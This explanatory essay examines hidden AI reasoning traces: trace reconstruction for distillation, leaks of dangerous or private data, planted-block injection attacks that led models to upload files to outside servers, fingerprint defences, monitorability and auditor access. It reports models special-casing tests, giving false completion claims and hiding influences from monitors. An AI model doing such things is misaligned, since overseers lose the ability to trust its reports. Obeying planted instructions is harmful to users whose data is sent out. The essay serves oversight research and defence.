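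They then asked what a competitor could do without the traces. They summarized an open model's readable traces and trained a second model to reconstruct each trace from its question, answer and summary. The open model was either R1, which is about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, or a much weaker relative of R1. The second model could then generate plausible traces for the answers and summaries of GPT-5.4 mini, whose real traces were hidden from them. The table gives Qwen's scores after each kind of training.

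| What Qwen trained on | MATH500 (mathematics) | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2% | 28.3% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% | 0.8% |
| Its answers and summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Traces from R1's weak relative | 63.2% | 19.7% | 22.9% |
| Traces reconstructed with the weak relative's help | 73.2% | 31.6% | 25.6% |
| Traces from R1 | 72.2% | 43.7% | 33.2% |
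| Traces reconstructed with R1's help | 76.0% | 43.7% | 28.9% |
| The same, without summaries | 71.8% | 41.6% | 27.7% |

Training Qwen directly on the summaries severely damaged its performance. Zhang and colleagues print one summary that mostly lists steps ("Finally, I'll solve the resulting equations") without carrying them out, and Qwen may have learned to do the same. When used as material for reconstruction, the summaries added about four points in mathematics and two on JEEBench.

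Qwen learned more from the reconstructed traces, but "steal" in the title overstates these results a little. Traces reconstructed with the weak relative raised Qwen's scores on the first two tests by only two or three points. Those reconstructed with R1 worked much better, but a competitor could have matched the JEEBench score by training on R1's own traces, without querying GPT-5.4 mini. None of the reconstructed traces improved Qwen's programming. The method might be more useful against a model far ahead of every open one, and its results improved with more data, reaching 80.8% on MATH500 with 15,000 responses. Collecting 10,000 responses cost $173.

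A summary that keeps the essential steps may be nearly as useful for training another model as the full trace. In a small distillation study, *Conscious Data Contribution via Community-Driven Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2025), detailed traces had no consistent advantage over very short or summarized ones. A provider that makes its summaries more informative for customers therefore probably makes them more useful to competitors too.

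Panfilov and colleagues also looked for signs that somebody had already trained a model on hidden traces. They gave Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, the first 1% of a decoded trace from Claude Opus 4.8 and let it continue. On 29 of 30 questions, its answer shared more wording with Claude's than it did without this start. Another open model, Inkling, showed no comparable change. The researchers call the result suggestive but say it cannot establish distillation. Kimi-K3 might have learned Claude's style from published answers.

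### Dangerous details and planted instructions

A trace can contain dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer. Panfilov and colleagues demonstrated this with a question about car theft. Opus 4.8's answer only advised manufacturers on making cars harder to steal, but the decoded trace described the weaknesses that thieves exploit. This single example involved well-known weaknesses, so it shows that dangerous information could leak this way, but not how much an attacker could have learned. A more capable model reasoning about weapons would be a greater concern, though that is an extrapolation.

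Besides extracting information from a block, an attacker could use one to plant a malicious instruction. The attacker would get a model to reason about the instruction, then place the resulting block in a session that other people will continue. In one test, Panfilov and colleagues planted an instruction to send copies of presentations to an outside server. When GPT-5.6 Sol received the block along with an unrelated request for a script to edit a presentation, it wrote a script that also uploaded the file. In a second test, Opus 4.7 continued a long research session containing a planted block and uploaded its notes after every change. The researchers give no success rate for either test.

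A customer who resumed a colleague's delivery session could fall victim to this and have no way to notice, because the visible conversation would look normal. If blocks were readable, a person or a program could search them for instructions, and the customer would have a better chance of catching the problem.

### What providers changed

The researchers told the providers about the attacks before publishing, and every provider acknowledged the report. By August 2026 the attacks no longer worked. According to the post by Panfilov and colleagues, the providers had mostly tightened their checks on blocks, for example by tying each block to its conversation and to the model that generated it.

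The simplest protection is to keep traces on the provider's server and give the customer only a random identifier, but this requires storage and complicates the service. If the customer keeps the blocks, Panfilov and colleagues propose adding a fingerprint to each one that depends on where it belongs. Leaving out two random values that make it harder to guess, the fingerprint is

fingerprint = H(user, session, H(previous block))

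where H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short string that changes if the text does. If a stranger submits the block, the user is different, the fingerprint doesn't match and the provider rejects it. The difficulty is that customers have good reasons to move blocks around. They shorten long conversations, branch off from them and switch to cheaper models partway through. The proposal allows for this by leaving the model out of the fingerprint and having the provider keep a compact record of the parts a customer removes. It makes attacks more expensive, but an attacker who replayed a whole conversation in order might still succeed.

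New fingerprints can't protect blocks that people have already published. A provider has to retire the old keys to protect those blocks, which also prevents customers from resuming old sessions unless it reissues their blocks.

None of this makes a trace fully secret, because the model that continues the conversation has to read it and might still be persuaded to repeat it. The researchers call such reasoning "semi-hidden". Matthew Green found another leak that better encryption would not stop. He had a model reason longer when a secret digit was 1 than when it was 0. The visible replies were the same, but the size of the block revealed the digit. So did the response time, which a customer can measure even without seeing any blocks.

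### Leaks that need no attack

A model can also disclose private details without anyone trying to extract them. Suppose one of the three test orders contains a real customer's address. The delivery agent might copy the address into its trace to keep the orders apart, then repeat it in a code comment. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green et al., 2025) reports that traces often contain sensitive user data, some of which accidentally ends up in outputs. When models reasoned for longer, their answers became more cautious, but their traces leaked more.

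*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) measures leaks in the reasoning trace and the answer separately. Four models each attempted 1,000 tasks in which an agent could reveal a sensitive conclusion. In 2,855 of the 4,000 cases the conclusion appeared in both the trace and the answer, in 440 only in the trace, in 402 only in the answer, and in 303 in neither. When the answer did not reveal the conclusion, the trace still did in 440 of 743 cases (59%). Turning reasoning on reduced the leak rate in answers from 89.4% to 81.4%.

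*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in open models. With reasoning turned on, the share of Qwen3 8B's answers that leaked protected records fell from 55% to 42%, but 65% of its replies exposed a record in either the trace or the answer. Across the models tested, 3% to 49% of complete replies leaked only in the trace. An instruction not to repeat personal data in the trace made no significant difference, which fits OpenAI's finding that most models had little control over their traces.

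Hiding the trace from users contains this kind of leak only while the trace stays hidden, so anyone who logs traces has to protect the logs as carefully as the original records.

### Does a leak make traces harder to monitor?

None of these studies measured how a leak affects monitorability, so what follows is argument. If a stranger decoded the delivery agent's admission, the agent would be no less likely to write it next time.

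As with traces shown to users, there is a danger that the developer might respond to a leak by training the model to keep embarrassing details out of its traces. A monitor checking whether an agent misuses customer data needs to see the agent's reasoning about that data. Fixing the encryption, or deleting traces once a monitor has read them and the model no longer needs them, would address the leak without hiding evidence from the monitor.

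Panfilov and colleagues also recommend training models to refuse requests to transcribe their hidden reasoning. This seems less risky, because a grader can score the refusal without seeing any trace, but some feedback spillover is still possible. When a customer asks the delivery agent for its earlier reasoning, the agent writes a new trace before replying. If new traces that repeat the old admission lead to forbidden disclosures more often, training will teach the agent to repeat it less often in those traces. This training would not directly discourage the admission in the original trace, but the same weights produce both kinds of trace, so a general habit of secrecy could spread to the original kind.

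Refusal training could also interfere with OpenAI's method of asking a model follow-up questions about what it has done. A model that learns to treat every question about its reasoning as an attack would be less useful to an investigator. A developer could measure this by comparing the model's answers to such questions before and after the training.

Traces that become public may also enter the training data of later models. Those models could learn from decoded traces and the open traces of models such as R1, which are ordinary text, but not from reasoning that is still encrypted. Some of the GPT traces that the researchers decoded were compressed, repetitive and hard to follow. A model trained on many of these might pick up the style, which would make its reasoning harder to monitor even if its developer had never graded its traces. Public traces in which a model discusses its grader or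 a monitor could also teach later models what developers look for. Developers can filter known traces out of their data, but unlabeled traces pasted into ordinary web pages would be hard to find.

Planted blocks pose a more immediate problem. A monitor that reads only what the delivery agent has just written might find "Continue as planned" and flag nothing, because the plan is in a block that arrived with the request. The provider can decrypt that block, so its monitor should read the old reasoning along with the new.

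## What do users and outside auditors lose?

Keeping the delivery agent's trace secret has drawbacks even if nobody ever decodes it. A customer who could read "The tests only use three orders" might reply with fifty more orders or tell the agent where to look for the bug. Without the trace, the customer has only the edited function and the false message, and must work out from the code what the agent had already written down.

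A correct answer doesn't show that the reasoning behind it was sound. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 step-by-step solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and looked for the first false step in each. Of the 154 solutions with the right answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a false step. The models wrote these solutions for a reader, so the share may differ in hidden traces. A customer who sees only the answer can't tell which right answers were reached through a false step.

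An answer can also leave out what influenced it. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of how reasoning models respond to hints, reports that the models acknowledged some hints in their traces but not in their answers. Its two automatic methods for judging faithfulness gave overall figures of 69.7% and 82.6%, so any exact number for the gap is uncertain. If the delivery agent blamed a rounding error only because the customer had suggested one, that influence might appear in the trace but not in the closing message.

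Developers who build products on a model lose a way to debug them. Willison complained that he could run a complex prompt on o1 and not see key details of how the model had handled it. OpenAI advised developers who add retrieved documents to an o1 prompt to include only the most relevant ones, because the model might otherwise overcomplicate its response. A developer who could read the reasoning trace could probably see which document had misled the model, instead of having to remove documents one at a time and rerun the prompt.

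### Paying for reasoning and studying it

Customers pay for reasoning they can't read. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the facts of European Court of Human Rights cases and asked it to decide whether a state had violated the right to freedom of expression. They recorded how many tokens OpenAI billed for the hidden reasoning and for the visible assessment, and how often the summary of the reasoning was empty.

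| Guidance in the prompt | Hidden tokens per case | Visible tokens per case | Hidden share | Empty summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task only | 1,709 | 1,341 | 56% | 50% |
| An expert's list of reasoning steps | 2,016 | 963 | 68% | 20% |
| Steps the model drew from the Court's own guide | 3,550 | 1,230 | 74% | 7% |

The last row is high partly because the researchers set the model to reason harder. In every row, customers pay for more hidden text than visible text and can't judge whether the extra reasoning was worth the money. They also have to trust the provider's count. The traces that Panfilov and colleagues recovered closely matched the billed lengths, which suggests the counts are accurate, but customers can't repeat the check now that the providers have blocked the attack.

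The same study shows what researchers lose. Raina and colleagues evaluated only the visible assessment because they couldn't see the original reasoning, and the summary of it might not have been faithful. In early experiments, they had found that models memorize well-known cases, and GPT-5.4's training data extended past the publication of some of the judgments they used. The raw trace might have shown whether the model was working out a case or remembering it. Korbak and colleagues similarly mention that traces can help developers notice when a test doesn't reflect how a model behaves in real use. An outside researcher who runs the same test on a closed model can't check the traces for this.

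Auditors looking for misbehaviour lose still more. Those who see only actions and outputs are like the weaker monitor in OpenAI's 2025 experiment, which missed far more cheating than a monitor that could also read the trace. The gap is probably narrower for GPT-6 Astra than for its predecessor, because a monitor can learn less from its traces and more from its actions.

Asking the model follow-up questions is a poor replacement for reading its reasoning trace. OpenAI found that such questions helped a monitor less when it could read only the reply, which is all a customer gets, than when it could also read the trace.

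### Do people benefit from reading traces?

People might not use the full trace well if they had it. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten logic problems in the style of an American law school entrance test, with an AI model to help. One group saw only the model's answer, another saw the answer with a summary of the model's reasoning, and a third read the full trace and could then press a button to see the answer. The researchers included problems that the models got wrong so that participants would have mistakes to catch.

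The group with summaries scored no better than the group with answers alone, although they trusted the model more and found it more pleasant to use. The group with full traces scored worse. The researchers had predicted that either kind of reasoning would improve people's scores. All three groups overestimated how well they had done, and the group with full traces overestimated the most.

The result for summaries is the more reliable one, because both of those groups used GPT-5. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-5's raw traces, so Fernandes and colleagues had to use gpt-oss-20b for the third group. They chose problems on which the two models performed equally well, but the traces still came from a different model, and those participants also had to ask for the answer. The study therefore can't show how much of the harm came from the full trace itself. (This is one more cost of hiding traces, since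 it prevented a clean test of whether hiding them matters.)

Raw traces are also unpleasant to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated R1's traces as less predictable, comprehensible and faithful than summaries or explanations written afterwards, and found them the most demanding and frustrating. In *What Is Reasoning*, Ronacher (2026) regrets that providers hide traces but thinks the traces' length and confusion are probably a good reason to keep them separate from what users normally see.

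These findings weaken the case for showing everyone the full trace much more than the case for letting people read it when they have a reason to. A person solving a logic problem has to follow an argument, but the delivery agent's customer only needs to find one sentence, and could have another model search for it.

### Can a summary replace the trace?

Summaries have the advantage that people will read them, but what they leave out matters. Panfilov and colleagues compared displayed summaries with the hidden reasoning they had recovered. The hidden text was about five times as long, and some summaries distorted it. The difference in length alone proves little, because a summarizer could cut four-fifths of a trace by dropping repeated arithmetic. Distortion is worse, because a reader who has only the summary can't detect it.

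People's impressions are a poor guide to how faithful an explanation is. Participants rated summaries of R1's traces as more faithful than the traces, although a summarizer that reads only the trace has no additional information about how R1 reached its answer. They were probably rating how convincing the text was. That would also fit the results on the law-school problems, where summaries raised trust without improving anyone's score.

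Summaries may be more useful for predicting whether an answer is right. According to Yeadon and colleagues, Algaba and colleagues (2026) compared how much summaries and full traces help readers make such predictions. The benefit varied substantially with the reader's strength and whether the reader could see the original prompt. A summary might therefore be enough for some auditors but useless to others.

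None of this establishes how often a summary keeps an admission of misbehaviour. A provider could measure it with the tests it already uses for traces. In the earlier example, a monitor that read the delivery agent's traces caught 16 of 20 dishonest attempts and had a g-mean² of 0.72. If it read the summaries instead, caught 6 of the 20 and raised the same number of false alarms, its score would fall to 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the drop would measure the loss from summarizing. Outsiders could run this experiment on an open model with their own summarizer, but they couldn't learn from the result how well OpenAI's or Anthropic's summarizer performs.

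### The developer as the only reader

When only the developer can read a trace, the developer collects the evidence about its own product, judges it and decides how much to publish. For example, OpenAI published its monitor's summary of a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol falsely claimed to have verified an equation. Outsiders can't read the trace to see whether the summary was fair, or search for similar cases that OpenAI left out.

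The developer also has a stake in the result, since an alarming trace could delay a release. But the arrangement would be weak even if every developer were honest. Anthropic's February 2026 assurance about its training was wrong by accident, and Anthropic revised its account of Claude Opus 4 only after METR asked for details. An outside reader may also ask a question nobody inside the company has thought of.

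Developers reply that making reasoning traces public would make them less faithful. In its January 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend public disclosure, so that developers can prioritize faithful reasoning without outside pressure to "sanitize" it. It does recommend that developers publish their monitorability evaluations and report the results with their models. This would give outsiders comparable scores, but developers would still be testing their own models.

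The reply is partly convincing, although there is little evidence that displaying traces leads to training, and the Forum represents companies that gain commercially from secrecy. But the argument is about public display. An auditor who reads traces in confidence doesn't post embarrassing excerpts or cancel a subscription, so confidential access should create much less pressure to tidy the traces.

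### Raw traces for selected evaluators

One alternative is to show raw traces only to people with a good reason to see them. The post *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* argues for full traces for businesses that use a model in critical work, enough data for safety researchers to test their methods, and decision processes that regulators of high-risk systems can audit.

Businesses and safety evaluators would need different terms for access to reasoning traces. A business could read the traces of its own requests, which contain its own data, but it would have to agree not to train a competing model on them. A safety evaluator would need traces from many kinds of task, which may include other customers' private information. The developer could instead supply traces from its own tests, or it could remove personal details first if the evaluator could check that nothing else important was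 removed.

The evaluator should also be able to choose which traces to read. If the delivery agent admits to special-casing in one attempt in a thousand, an evaluator needs about 3,000 randomly chosen traces for a 95% chance of reading at least one admission. A developer that picked the 3,000 itself could leave out every admission, perhaps without meaning to. Because several thousand traces from a leading model would be valuable to a competitor, the evaluator might read them on the developer's computers and take away only notes.

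An evaluator's judgment also depends on what else it sees. Yeadon and colleagues had eight language models look for errors in their physics solutions, with and without an answer that the prompt described as known to be correct. Seeing the true answer raised the models' average balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796. The share of wrong-answer solutions they flagged rose by about 30 percentage points, but they showed no sign of getting better at catching solutions that reached the right answer through a false step. When the researchers told seven of the models that a solution's wrong answer was correct, the share of these solutions they flagged fell by 66 percentage points, to well below the share they flagged when given no answer.

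The same thing could happen to an auditor who reads a trace after the developer has said that the attempt was honest. The evidence comes from language models and physics problems, so it may not apply to human auditors, but as a precaution, evaluators can easily record their own verdicts before they see the developer's.

Outside evaluators also need to be free to publish what they find, apart from genuine trade secrets. Otherwise the developer still decides what the public learns. The developer has to keep the evaluators' verdicts out of training. If it kept adjusting a model until the evaluators stopped finding admissions, they would in effect become slow and expensive graders.

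Companies that voluntarily give access to a model's raw reasoning trace can withdraw it when it becomes inconvenient, which is a reason to require access by law. The law would have to name the raw trace explicitly, because a company could meet a vaguer duty to disclose a model's "reasoning" by handing over summaries. The regulator, like the customer, would then be unable to check those summaries against the trace.

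### Measuring reasoning that never becomes text

Even complete access to traces is of limited use if a model can do most of its thinking without writing. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to disclose how much unwritten reasoning their architectures allow. It proposes measuring this with opaque serial depth, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced. Opaque serial depth is roughly the length of the longest chain of calculations, each depending on the one before, that a system can carry out without passing through readable text.

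In a companion document, Redwood Research gives an approximate formula for an ordinary transformer:

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ length⌉ + 17)

Here width is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token, length is how many tokens it is processing, and the brackets mean rounding up. A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a length of 131,072 has a depth of about 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Writing a longer trace hardly changes the depth, because the count restarts at each new token, which is readable text. If the model instead passed an unreadable internal state from step to step, the depths would add up to more than five million over 1,000 steps.

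No open-source model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Redwood doesn't know the figures for closed models, though it would be surprised if any that reason in text had more than twice that depth. Redwood suggests that outside evaluators verify each company's figures, without necessarily seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements. The figures would cover internal prototypes as well as released models, provided they were at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. A company can abandon an unreadable design more easily at the prototype stage than after building a product on it.

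The disagreement over GPT-6 Astra shows why an independent figure would be useful. Redwood thinks the public evidence is consistent with a deeper architecture having contributed significantly to Astra's loss of monitorability. OpenAI is quite confident that the architecture was not the cause. OpenAI may well be right, since it knows the design and Redwood does not, but outsiders cannot check. Verified depths for Astra and its predecessor would help settle the question.

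The measure gives little information about what a model writes. If reinforcement learning trained the delivery agent to call its trick "fixture lookup, as before", the depth would not change, because Redwood counts ordinary words as readable even if training has made their meaning obscure. The formal definition also gives one open model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a high depth, which Redwood itself considers a flaw in the definition.

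Redwood Research wants outside experts to see unredacted results from companies' monitorability tests, run their own experiments and report publicly about every six months. In some experiments, the experts would take real cases of misbehaviour and check whether the reasoning trace spelled out the model's decision and plan, and which large steps of reasoning were missing. Redwood also wants companies to publish a policy on how they trade performance against monitorability when they choose an architecture. These measures would reveal some intellectual property, but Redwood thinks the public interest justifies that.

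### Models that anyone can run

Outsiders can run and study an open-weight model without anyone's permission. A business that ran the delivery agent on gpt-oss could keep all the traces, search them for the cause of a failure and set up its own monitor. A researcher could repeat another group's experiment on the same weights and calculate the model's opaque serial depth from its published design. This is why so many monitorability experiments use gpt-oss, R1 or Qwen. Their results may not hold for the strongest closed models, which differ in size, in training and sometimes in how much reasoning they write out.

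A company that builds a service on an open model can hide the model's traces from its customers, even though the model's developer can't. The company can also train its copy further, and might teach it to write traces that please those customers.

Open weights don't reveal how the original developer trained the model either. If a gpt-oss trace contains no admission, a reader can't tell from the weights whether the model had nothing to admit or a grader had penalized admissions during training. To find out, an auditor would need the developer's training records, including the text each grader received.
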